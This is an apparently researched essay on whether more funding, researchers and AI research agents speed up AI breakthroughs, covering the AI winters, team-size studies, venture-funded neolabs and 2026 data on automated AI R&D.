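Kedrick and colleagues describe what happened to papers after publication. Their method can identify a gap only after someone has written the paper that opens it. It might then help predict where follow-up work will appear, since larger gaps attracted more research on the concepts around them. It does not predict when the next gap will open, or whether the paper that opens it will be as important as the one that introduced the transformer.

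The number of open gaps could still serve as a rough measure of the stock of ideas, because each gap is a set of known concepts with unexplored connections. Fast-moving fields such as computer science open many gaps but also close them quickly, so the count can stay low even when ideas are plentiful. Interpreting the count also requires knowing how often filling a gap leads to a breakthrough.

Link prediction and gap detection are therefore better at predicting which topics will attract research than which advances will change it. A stricter test would be to apply both methods to the network of AI concepts as it stood shortly before each known breakthrough, and check whether either singled out the concepts involved. But four reference cases since 2012 are too few to estimate either method's accuracy.

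## What happened when funding and researcher numbers changed

Citation scores cannot reliably identify individual breakthroughs, so another way to test forecasts based on research inputs is to look at periods when those inputs changed sharply. AI has had two well-known contractions, two large government programmes in the 1980s and a recent wave of heavily funded research companies. None was a controlled experiment, because governments and investors usually changed funding in response to how the research was going.

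### The AI winters

In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill to review AI. In his report, published in 1973, Lighthill concluded that the field had not produced the major results its researchers had promised. His main technical objection was the "combinatorial explosion". A program that weighs ten options at each step must consider 1,000 sequences for three steps but a trillion for twelve, so methods that solved toy problems failed on real ones. The council then withdrew most of its support for AI, and only a few British universities kept substantial groups. In the United States, DARPA also cut back on open-ended AI research during the 1970s.

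Useful ideas still appeared. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima, who worked for Japan's public broadcaster NHK, presented the neocognitron, an ancestor of convolutional networks. The British cuts also led some researchers to move abroad rather than stop their work. Geoffrey Hinton, who had earned his doctorate at Edinburgh, struggled to get funding in Britain and went to California, where he worked with David Rumelhart. A cut in one country is therefore a poor test of what happens when the whole field shrinks.

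The second contraction began around 1987. Companies had been selling expert systems, programs that apply human specialists' rules, and expensive computers built to run them. Cheaper general-purpose computers came to match the specialized ones, customers found the programs costly to maintain, and DARPA reduced its spending. Yet researchers combined backpropagation with convolutional networks in 1989, and Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the LSTM in 1997. These advances came from neural-network researchers, whereas most of the lost funding had gone to expert systems. The winters do not stand out in Douglas and Verstyuk's model either, though it has little data for them.

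Over a longer period, the record fits the effort view better. Of the five reference advances, one dates from 1986 and the other four from 2012 to 2024, when the field was far larger. If breakthroughs had arrived at a constant rate from 1987 to 2024, the chance of all four falling in the last 13 years would have been only 1.4%. But this result depends on which advances are counted. If the LSTM is included, the chance of at least four falling in those years is 5%, and if the convolutional network of 1989 is included too, it is 11%. Computing power also grew enormously, so better hardware could explain the change as much as more researchers could.

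### The Fifth Generation project and Strategic Computing

In 1982 Japan's trade ministry launched the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year programme to develop computers that could hold conversations, translate languages and interpret pictures. It began with about 40 researchers on loan from companies. They chose logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the computer works out what follows, and designed machines with many processors to do this quickly. Over the ten years the project cost more than 50 billion yen, or about $400 million.

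Its engineers built working machines, including one with 512 processors, and wrote a programming language for them. Few people outside the project used them, partly because ordinary computers kept getting faster. The project also fell far short of its goals for language and vision. In 1992 the ministry offered the software free to anyone.

DARPA began its billion-dollar Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983, partly in response to the Japanese project. The agency wanted a self-driving army vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage battles. The vehicle followed roads slowly in tests, but it made errors when light and shadow changed.

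Some of DARPA's money led to useful work. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University used statistical methods to improve speech recognition, and Dean Pomerleau trained a small neural network there to steer a van by observing a human driver. However, neither programme produced an advance that most AI researchers later built on.

This counts against the effort view but does not refute it. AI had one reference advance in the 26 years before AlexNet, so the expected number in a decade was about 0.4. If the new programmes doubled research effort for ten years, and breakthroughs have an elasticity of 0.4 with respect to effort, the chance of a decade with no breakthrough would fall only from 68% to 60%.

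Both programmes also invested heavily in rule-based reasoning. If many teams share an approach, they can all fail for the same reason, so such a surge raises the chance of a breakthrough by less than the number of new researchers suggests. Computers can now do what the Japanese planners wanted, but with large neural networks.

### Small groups and their hidden inputs

The researchers who revived neural networks had much less money. In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research began giving a few hundred thousand dollars a year to a group led by Hinton that included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. In 2012, Hinton and two of his students in Toronto produced AlexNet.

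The table compares AlexNet with the transformer and GPT-3. The last two columns cover only the final training of the largest model.

| Advance | Authors | Hardware or cost | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 3 | Two video-game GPUs for five to six days | About 5 × 10^17 |
| Transformer (2017) | 8 | Eight GPUs for three and a half days | About 2 × 10^19 |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 31 | More than $12 million (outside estimate) | About 3 × 10^23 |

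The number of authors grew tenfold in eight years, while the amount of computing grew about 600,000-fold. Two of these advances took little money to train, but the final training was only part of their cost. AlexNet was trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs that nearly 50,000 online workers had helped to label. Video-game players had in effect paid for the development of the GPUs it ran on. The transformer paper had eight authors, most of them at Google, which was also paying many other researchers whose projects did not change the field.

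Lean successes are also easy to overrate because, as Merton noted of discoveries in general, the record seldom includes the people who failed. If 300 lean research groups existed in 2005 and one produced a breakthrough by 2012, a funder would have had to support all 300 to be sure of backing the one that succeeded. Nobody has a list of such groups, so nobody can calculate how often lean research succeeds.

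### Money that follows success

After AlexNet won its competition, Google paid a reported $44 million for a new company whose only staff were Hinton and the two students. Lighthill's report led the British research council to cut its AI funding because results had been disappointing. In both cases, funding rose or fell with progress, and progress changed first.

When funders favor promising research areas, a simple comparison of funding and results can badly overstate what the extra money achieved. Suppose that two areas each receive $10 million, and funders then double the budget of the more promising one. That area produces five advances and the other produces two. If the promising area would have produced four advances without the increase, the extra $10 million led to only one, not the three that the comparison suggests.

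Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2015), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, worked around this problem in medicine. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) ranks grant applications and funds the highest-ranked until the money runs out. An application close to the cut-off succeeds or fails partly because of which applications from unrelated areas it happens to compete with. Some research areas therefore receive more money than others for reasons that have little to do with their scientific promise, and Azoulay and colleagues used these differences to estimate the effect of funding.

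*NIH Funding Spurs Private Patenting* (National Bureau of Economic Research, 2015) reported that an extra $10 million in NIH funding led to a net increase of 2.3 patents by private companies, and 3.1 within the research area that received the money. This is much better evidence that research money causes results than any comparison from AI's history.

Much of the benefit also appears outside the laboratories that receive the grants. SSTI, an American organisation that follows science policy, describes a separate study of 365,380 NIH grants from 1980 to 2007. Only 8.4% of them led directly to a patent, but 30.8% produced research cited in private companies' patents. These counts do not show how many patents would have existed without the grants.

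Patents are an imperfect measure of breakthroughs. A company can patent a minor variation on an existing drug, and many of the main advances in AI became influential through papers and free software. At 2.3 patents per $10 million, each extra patent costs about $4.3 million. If one patent in a thousand were a breakthrough, each breakthrough would cost about $4.3 billion. If one in ten thousand were, it would cost about $43 billion. The NIH study does not show which figure is closer, and medical research may be a poor guide to AI.

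### Whether large fields hold back new ideas

Growth in a field might make each researcher less likely to change it. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, propose two reasons. When reviewers and readers have too many papers to read, they judge new work by how it relates to papers they already know, which encourages authors to stay close to famous work. New ideas may also arrive so quickly that none holds people's attention long enough to spread through the field.

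They tested this on 90 million papers and 1.8 billion citations in 241 subjects, comparing years in which a subject produced few papers with years in which it produced many. The table's first three columns come from their fitted trends, and the last is the number of papers multiplied by the share in the third column.

| Papers in the subject that year | Share with a CD index above 0 | Share in the most disruptive 5% of all papers | Highly disruptive papers |
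|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49% | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 27% | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 13% | 0.6% | 600 |

The number of highly disruptive papers still rises as a subject grows, although Chu and Evans emphasise the falling shares. A subject with a hundred times as many papers has about seven times as many highly disruptive ones, an elasticity of about 0.4. This happens to match the AI Impacts survey's figure for researchers. But the elasticity falls from about 0.6 for the first tenfold increase in papers to 0.2 for the second, so a forecaster who used 0.4 for an already large field might overestimate the gain from further growth.

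The most-cited papers are also harder to displace in large fields. Chu and Evans ranked the 50 most-cited papers in each field every year and measured how closely the ranking matched the next year's. The correlation rose from 0.25 in fields with 1,000 papers a year to 0.74 in those with 100,000. Papers that joined the most-cited 0.1% typically took nine years to do so in small fields and less than a year in the largest. This suggests that work in the largest fields rarely reaches the top by spreading slowly between groups.

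The effect of a field's size is hard to separate from that of its age, because most fields grow as they get older. A young field might try many directions, find a good one and then both expand and settle down. In their *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans found that, after adjusting for subject and year, a tenfold increase in papers raised the correlation between one year's ranking and the next by only 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. At that rate, a hundredfold increase would account for 0.18 of the difference between 0.25 and 0.74. They acknowledge that other causes are possible. Longer reference lists also tend to lower the CD index, which weakens the figures for disruptiveness.

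Deep learning is a counterexample. AI was among the ten largest subjects in the data, yet neural networks displaced most of its established methods after 2012. A blog post, *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021), attributes this to how easily other people can test a new tool. Any laboratory with a suitable GPU could check that networks like AlexNet worked, so researchers did not have to wait for leading figures' approval. New theories are harder to check and may have more difficulty gaining acceptance in a crowded field.

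### Small teams and large teams

A funder who pays for a hundred new researchers can organise them into a few large teams or many small ones. Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, compared large and small teams using more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. The version published in *Nature* in 2019, *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, covers more than 65 million.

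In the earlier version, as teams grew from one person to fifty, papers fell by 70% on its scale of disruptiveness, patents by 30% and software by 50%. Solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write a paper among the 5% most cited, but 72% more likely to write one among the 5% most disruptive. Small teams also drew on older and less popular work, and other researchers took longer to notice their results.

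People who work alone may choose different subjects from people who work in teams, so Wu, Wang and Evans compared papers by the same person in teams of different sizes and accounted for topic. Nearly two thirds of the difference remained. They also found that the pattern did not hold consistently in engineering and computing, an exception that matters for AI. This was because researchers in those fields publish much of their work at conferences, and the database of papers covered only journals.

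Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli challenged the result in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024). Larger teams cite more references, which lowers their disruption scores. After adjusting for this and for changes over time, they found that disruptiveness rose slightly with team size. The difference between teams of 2 and teams of 25 was 0.09 standard deviations, which they regard as noise.

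Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, replied that the critics had counted citations for only five years, which is too short to capture small teams' slower successes. They used the critics' model to reproduce the positive effect of team size over five years, but counting citations for ten years or more restored the small teams' advantage.

In *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, Huang and Xie (2026) analysed about 47 million papers. They randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until teams of every size had similar reference lists. Disruptiveness then rose with team size for every period they tried, from two years to thirty.

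This correction may favour large teams. A solo author's ten references probably include the work the paper builds on most directly, but ten references drawn at random from a large team's list of forty may leave that work out. Later authors would then seem to have stopped citing the large team's predecessors when they had not. Huang and Xie acknowledge that deleting references changes which predecessors remain, and they use the exercise to diagnose the index, not to prove that larger teams cause more disruption.

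They also created a new measure, called 1D, which calculates the index against one reference at a time and averages the results. The average 1D score rises from 0.19 for solo authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. Given a Nobel Prize-winning paper and an ordinary one, 1D ranks the prizewinner higher 98% of the time, compared with 73% for the standard index.

But the new measure's formula gives higher scores to papers with many citations. Suppose 200 papers cite a reference. If a later paper has 1,000 citations, and 5% of the papers citing it also cite that reference, the later paper scores 0.78 against the reference. A paper with 20 citations and the same 5% overlap scores only 0.08. Prizewinning papers and papers by large teams usually have many citations, so citation counts may explain part of both results.

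A forecaster also needs the number of breakthroughs per researcher, which none of these studies measured. If ten people can write either one joint paper or ten separate ones in a year, the joint paper has to be ten times as likely as each separate paper to be a breakthrough for the expected number to be the same. An increase in average score from 0.19 to 0.25 is far too small to show that. But some projects, such as GPT-3, are too large for one person and would not get done if the team were split up.

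Funding may remove any advantage that small teams have. Among papers from 2008 to 2012 that acknowledged support from major government agencies, Wu, Wang and Evans found that small teams were no more disruptive than large ones. This may be because reviewers chose safe projects, or because researchers felt bound to the plans they had submitted. In the University of Chicago's *Bigger teams aren’t always better in science and tech*, Evans advises funders to behave like venture capitalists and support many small, separate efforts, most of which will fail.

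### The neolabs

Venture capitalists are now doing something similar with AI research. Ilya Sutskever, a co-author of AlexNet and former chief scientist of OpenAI, made the best-known argument for this in a November 2025 podcast interview. He called 2012–2020 an age of research and 2020–2025 an age of scaling, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026). In his view, more data and computing power will still bring improvements but probably not another fundamental leap, so AI is returning to an age of research. He thinks a basic weakness of current models is that they are much worse than people at applying what they have learned to new situations.

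The reference advances give this division little support. Three of the four fall in Sutskever's first period and only one, o1, in the second, but the first period was longer. If breakthroughs arrived at a constant rate, the second period would have about a 50% chance of containing at most one of the four.

Estimates of the number of neolabs depend on the definition. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites a count by *The Economist* of 29 companies founded over two years, which had raised a total of $23 billion. The investment firm Radical Ventures counts more than 40 with $40 billion, but it invests in AI companies itself. Even the larger sum is modest compared with the $222 billion that American AI startups raised in 2025, according to figures in Mint's *These billion-dollar AI startups have no products, no revenue & eager investors*.

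The companies' goals vary widely. The table shows each company's total funding if the press has reported it, and its largest reported round if not.

| Company | Reported funding | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence (SSI) | $8 billion | Superhuman AI that is safe, with few public details |
| Reflection AI | $2 billion | An open-source model |
| Thinking Machines Lab | $2 billion | AI that users can adapt to their own purposes |
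| Flapping Airplanes | $1.2 billion | Training and running models with less data and computing power |
| AMI Labs | More than $1 billion | Models of the physical world that learn from video and spatial data |
| Humans& | $480 million | AI that helps people work together |
| Periodic Labs | $300 million | Automating scientific research |
| Mirendil | $200 million | AI for research in fields such as biology and materials |
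| Noeri | $110 million | Systems that keep learning after their release |

Mint reports the sums for Reflection AI, Humans& and Periodic Labs, and Singh reports those for SSI and Thinking Machines Lab. Ámbito's *Neolabs* reports the two rounds for Flapping Airplanes and the one for Mirendil. Mirendil's founders left Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Ex-Anthropic researchers launch AI startup Mirendil to tackle scientific research*. Noeri announced its own figure. LeCun started AMI Labs after leaving Meta because he doubts that language models can understand the physical world.

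Only some of these companies are good tests of whether money produces breakthroughs. Flapping Airplanes and AMI Labs are looking for new methods, whereas Reflection AI could succeed by building a good open model with known methods.

The neolabs also add fewer researchers to the field than one might expect from their funding, because many of their leading people came from OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and universities. Mint reports that they are drawing promising students away from academia. If a researcher makes a breakthrough at a neolab that she would otherwise have made at Google, her move has not added one. The neolabs may still change the rate of breakthroughs if they let able people work on ideas that their former employers would not have supported.

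SSI had just over 50 staff in August 2026 and has raised up to $160 million for each of them. Much of the money will probably buy chips. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* suggests that SSI will probably spend Nvidia's investment of about $5 billion on Nvidia's processors. If SSI succeeds, supporters of both the effort view and the compute view could cite it as evidence.

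The 29 companies have produced few results so far. Fewer than 35% had released a commercial product, and only slightly more than half had published any code. Thinking Machines Lab offers Tinker, a tool for customising existing models. When AMI Labs announced its funding in March 2026, it expected to need at least a year of research before its first applications, according to Exame's *Startup de ex-chefe de IA da Meta arrecada* (2026).

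SSI published no research in its first two years. In August 2026 one of its investors, Gavin Baker, said the company would soon launch its first model, and rumours spread that the model could keep learning as it was used. No public release was known by early October 2026. Even if the rumours were true, a secret method would not yet be a breakthrough, because other researchers could not build on it.

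### What would count for or against the effort view

A single success at a neolab would be weak evidence for the effort view, since AI was already producing about one breakthrough every three years. A clear rise in the number of breakthroughs across the field would be stronger evidence. At the old rate, the chance of three or more in the next three years is about 7%, and the chance of four or more is 1.5%. Even four would not show that the neolabs' money was responsible, unless several came from neolabs working on ideas that their founders' former employers had declined to pursue. Computing power and the use of AI in research are also growing, and either could raise the rate.

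Failure by the neolabs would take longer to interpret. If they had the same chance of a breakthrough each year as the whole field had between 2012 and 2024, they would still have a 21% chance of producing none in five years. That chance would not fall to 5% for almost ten years. Many of the companies will probably run out of money or change direction before then.

Forecasters can make the test fairer by listing the neolabs and their approaches now, and by agreeing now to count an advance only if competing laboratories adopt it within two years. They could also record how many researchers and chips each neolab has, to see whether those with more of either succeed more often. Without such a list, investors will remember the neolabs that succeed and forget the rest, as historians did with the small groups of the 2000s.

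## Whether AI systems doing research have sped up discovery

AI companies can now add research labour without hiring, by giving their staff AI agents that write code, run experiments and work on a task for hours with little help. If more research effort leads to more breakthroughs, adding a lot of this labour should eventually speed up discovery.

### How much research AI systems do

Anthropic grades its own research on a scale developed by Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where no human is involved. At AL4, an AI system completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development had reached AL4 by August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and none had reached AL5. Anthropic compiled these figures from internal records such as Slack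 messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that there is no standard method for such measurements and that AI systems may end up judging AI work.

OpenAI compares the working time of its agents with that of its researchers. In June 2026, the agents still worked fewer total hours than the researchers. By September, they worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every eight-hour day of human work, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), gives a later figure of 5.7 agent-days per researcher per day.

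AI agents fail at much of the research work they attempt. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models.

OpenAI also asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answers to two separate questions were 40% of their team's headcount and 30% of its computing power. If a team with agents can do without 40% of its people, each remaining person does the work of about 1.7 people (1/0.6). At 5.7 agent-days per researcher, an agent's day is then worth about an eighth of a person's. Under the illustrative weights used earlier for the return to research (one third for people and two thirds for compute), the two answers amount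 to 19% and 27% more research effort. These are opinions about a hypothetical trade, but they suggest a much smaller addition to research effort than the count of agent hours does.

Other estimates are higher. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that agents have probably more than doubled the productivity of Anthropic's researchers, because the company reports that contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before. But more code does not bring proportionally more progress. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck. A randomised trial would be better evidence, but METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) calls its trial method unreliable, because some developers declined to take part or kept some of their work out of the trial.

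For breakthroughs, the source of the ideas matters more than the hours worked. OpenAI's researchers said people had still produced most of the key ideas behind its GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra models. Those working on safety and post-training credited people with all the main ideas. Pretraining researchers developed some solutions jointly with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said Codex had suggested important ideas.

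The human advantage in judgment may not last. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic test that compared the research decisions of people and Claude models. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time, up from 50% for 2025 models.

### Public records of discovery

In *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, an August 2026 note for METR, Tom Cunningham (lead author of *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*) and Nate Rush used public records to plot discoveries in several fields over time. They checked whether the slope had changed around January 2026, when they thought the effects of AI might become visible. This method includes discoveries that people made with AI's help, without requiring anyone to decide how much credit the AI deserves. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and Cunningham and Rush warn that mistakes probably remain.

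The clearest acceleration was in finding software vulnerabilities, flaws that attackers could exploit. The fourth column of the table shows each count extrapolated to a full year and compared with 2025.

| Software | Reported in 2025 | Reported in 2026 | Yearly rate compared with 2025 | Share marked as AI discoveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8x | 42% |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11x | 46% |
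| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8x | 11% |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5x | 1.3% |

The number of serious flaws generally rose less than the total number reported. A security company's list of flaws that attackers had used grew by 10% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while all reported flaws grew by 45%. Attackers may take years to exploit a flaw, so the gap could still narrow.

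Mathematical discovery probably accelerated too, but it is harder to measure. Monthly submissions of combinatorics papers to the main preprint server roughly doubled between January and July 2026, but not every paper contains a discovery. Progress on lists of open problems that mathematicians drew up in advance is a better measure. The mathematician Ben Green keeps a list of 100 problems, and 13 of them have solutions dated between 2019 and 2025, just under two a year. In 2026, mathematicians had solved two more and half of a third by mid-August, and AI contributed to two of these three results. At the old rate, the chance of three or more results in that time would have been about 11%, so this is only weak evidence of a change. AI also helped to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem on a well-known list from 1998.

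METR found no clear acceleration in seven series on optimisation and algorithms, which are the closest to AI research itself:

- In the nanoGPT speed contest, entrants cut the time needed to train a small language model to a fixed level of error. AI systems had made five credited contributions, which added little to the overall gain. Progress became more regular in September 2025, possibly because some entrants used AI without saying so.
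- In a similar contest for recognising the small images of the CIFAR-10 dataset, an AI system from the company Hiverge cut the record time of 2.59 seconds by about 23%. Earlier records had included improvements of similar size.
- Stockfish kept gaining about 50 rating points a year. Its developers credited a language model with only one change, which made the program 0.6% faster.
- The other four series cover text compression, two measures of progress in mixed-integer programming (a type of optimisation) and the theoretical limit on the speed of matrix multiplication. None credits an AI system with an advance.

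Some of these series could hardly have shown a change so soon. One of the two optimisation series comes from the commercial solver Gurobi, which has one release a year, and its data end in 2025. The compression record has stood since October 2023, and the matrix multiplication limit has improved only six times since 2010. The result therefore depends mainly on Stockfish, the other optimisation series and the two speed contests.

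The AI contributions to nanoGPT were also small. *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, by Cunningham and Manish Shetty, describes two that saved about 1% each, one by replacing slow loops with faster library calls and the other by combining two operations on the chip. Muon, a new method of adjusting a network during training, had brought a 21% speedup. It would take about 20 improvements of 1% to match Muon, and nearly 200 to match the sevenfold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for the transformer.

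### Why some fields sped up and others did not

METR's researchers were puzzled that progress in optimisation had not sped up. In January 2026 another team had reported beating the best known results on all five optimisation problems it tried, using a simple method and very little computing power. Cunningham and Rush give four possible explanations.

People may have spent far more on finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic, for example, pledged up to $100 million of free use of its model to find and fix them. Language models may also be better at some kinds of problems than others. Companies may be keeping discoveries about AI algorithms secret, and poor records may hide an acceleration in some fields.

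The effects of spending and difficulty are hard to separate, because companies spend most where they expect agents to succeed. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more where results are easy to check. A working attack proves that a vulnerability exists, but the advantage of a new network design may show up only in a large experiment. Ease of checking can't be the whole explanation, because nanoGPT entries are also easy to check.

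The secrecy explanation is plausible. Google DeepMind announced in 2025 that its AlphaEvolve system had made one operation 23% faster, which cut the training time of its Gemini model by 1%. Companies may well have made similar improvements without announcing them. Anthropic also limits how much the public version of its Claude Fable 5 model helps users develop leading AI models. Outsiders who enter speed contests may therefore have weaker research tools than the companies' own staff.

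### When progress would sustain its own acceleration

Research by AI systems could have a much larger effect if better systems sped up work on their successors. Cunningham and colleagues calculated how strong this feedback would have to be for progress to keep accelerating even if companies stopped adding people and chips. They measured AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

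Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration multiplies three quantities:

return to research × e × c > 1

They set the return to research at 1, the middle value in the earlier calculation for AI companies. Here e is the proportional rise in research effort from one more ECI point, and c is the ECI points gained per unit rise in the natural logarithm of algorithmic efficiency. They estimated c at about 6.5 from how models' ECI scores rise with training compute, assuming that better algorithms raise capability as much as extra compute does. Doubling efficiency then adds about 4.5 points.

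Nobody has measured e, so Cunningham and colleagues calculated how large it would have to be for a better model to make up for the extra research effort that the next improvement needs. Given the other two numbers, e has to be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15. One more ECI point requires roughly 15% more algorithmic efficiency, which in turn requires roughly 15% more research effort, so a model that is one point better has to raise research effort by that much.

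They then roughly estimated the actual value. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic released the older model in February 2025, when studies had not shown that AI made engineers more productive. In 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Dividing the natural logarithm of 4 by 16 gives about 0.09, or a productivity gain of about 9% per point. Productivity would have had to rise about twelvefold over those 16 points to reach the threshold.

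The fourfold figure is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge, since it comes from a survey of the company's own staff. The staff were also describing Claude Mythos Preview, not the model in the 16-point comparison. A twofold gain would reduce the estimate to about 4%.

However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If agents had raised productivity by only 20% over the first eight points, it would have risen from 1.2x to 4x over the next eight, or 15% per point, which is almost exactly the threshold.

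The threshold is just as uncertain. Using the highest return to research calculated earlier for AI companies, about 2.1, would lower it to 7%, making the estimate of 9% high enough for self-sustaining acceleration. Using the lowest return, 0.4, would raise it to about 40%. The middle value of 1 also doesn't account for the computing power that runs agents. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that internal coding agents' share of its research compute had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher.

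Feedback below the threshold can still speed up research while companies keep adding people and chips. Feedback above the threshold may also be temporary if agents can improve only some parts of AI development. Suppose agents can make more efficient only the operations that account for half the cost of training a model. Making those operations ten times cheaper would cut the total by 45%, and even making them free would cut it by only 50%. Cunningham and colleagues call such temporary accelerations "growth spurts".

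They think agents could speed up measurable improvements while remaining less effective at major breakthroughs. But they allow that an agent trying to raise a benchmark score could discover something more general, such as a way for models to learn from far fewer examples.

### What kinds of ideas research agents produce

In one experiment, five agent frameworks running on five language models read sets of five published papers and proposed new, high-impact research. They produced 219,655 ideas in 12 fields, including computer science. The researchers compared the ideas with later papers by people who had cited at least one of the same starting papers.

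The AI ideas were more alike than the human papers and closer to the starting papers. They also matched the later direction of research less well. Agents that could search the literature produced ideas further from the starting papers, but not much closer to what researchers went on to study.

The estimated impact of the AI ideas was 21% lower than that of the human papers, based on how often similar papers had been cited. This estimate is crude because the same method only weakly predicted the citations of real papers, with a rank correlation of 0.155. Several of the language models were also small. The ideas from GPT-5.4, a more capable model, matched the human papers on estimated impact but still covered a narrower range.

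Only 10.5% of the AI ideas contained a research question that was absent from the starting papers, while 90.4% included a new method. The transformer was also a new method for an existing problem, and nobody could have measured its later influence from the text of the idea, so these figures don't show that agents are suited only to incremental work.

Clustering is a more direct problem for the effort view. If thousands of agents propose similar ideas, they duplicate much of one another's work, so λ in Jones's equation is lower for them than for people with varied interests.

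Human scientists who use AI show a similar pattern. University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities* describes a study of 41.3 million papers in which AI users published about three times as many papers as other scientists. But AI adoption was associated with a 4.6% fall in the range of topics studied, as AI users moved towards subjects with plentiful data. Productive scientists may be more likely to adopt AI, so the threefold difference probably overstates the tools' effect.

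### Too early, secret or short of chips

Supporters of the effort view can reply that it is too early to expect visible results. OpenAI's agents were still working fewer hours than its researchers in June 2026, two months before METR published its note. If agents add about 25% to research effort, as the staff survey suggests, and λ is 0.4, progress would speed up by only about 9% at first, and algorithmic efficiency would grow 3.3x a year instead of 3x. Current estimates of that growth, such as the one by Whitfill and colleagues, are far too uncertain to show such a small difference.

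An effect of AI on the rate of breakthroughs would take even longer to detect. At the rate of four in 13 years, the expected number between January and mid-August 2026 was about 0.2. If AI had tripled the rate, there would still have been a 57% chance of no breakthroughs in that time.

Secrecy is a weaker defence, because a company can hide a method more easily than the performance of the models that use it. On OpenAI's internal version of the ECI, leading models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. More computing power or differences between the two versions could explain why OpenAI's figure is about 17% higher. Companies could still have large secret discoveries that they have not yet used in finished models.

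A shortage of compute for experiments could also limit what agents achieve, especially if extra researchers are a poor substitute for it. Agents need chips to run, so they may compete for compute with the experiments they are meant to speed up. OpenAI expects compute to become a more important constraint as other bottlenecks ease. Experiments per active experimenter at the company reached a record in August 2026, but agent use and the supply of compute had both grown, so it is unclear which was responsible.

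Later data could help distinguish between these explanations. If it was too early to see an effect, the public speed records should start to improve faster as agents do more of the work. If companies are hiding their discoveries, their models should improve faster for a given amount of training compute. Outsiders could check this if companies published the compute figures that Cunningham and colleagues request. If experimental compute is the limit, teams with more of it should gain more from the same agents.

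Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, warn that the existing data, which come mainly from benchmarks, may not reflect how far companies have automated their research. A record of who or what originated each major technical advance would be the most useful addition for forecasting breakthroughs, and Cunningham and colleagues also ask companies to publish this. If agents begin to originate methods that rival laboratories adopt, forecasters should count their labour as research effort towards breakthroughs. But if agents mostly keep finding savings of 1%, even a hundredfold rise in their hours may do little to speed up the next breakthrough.
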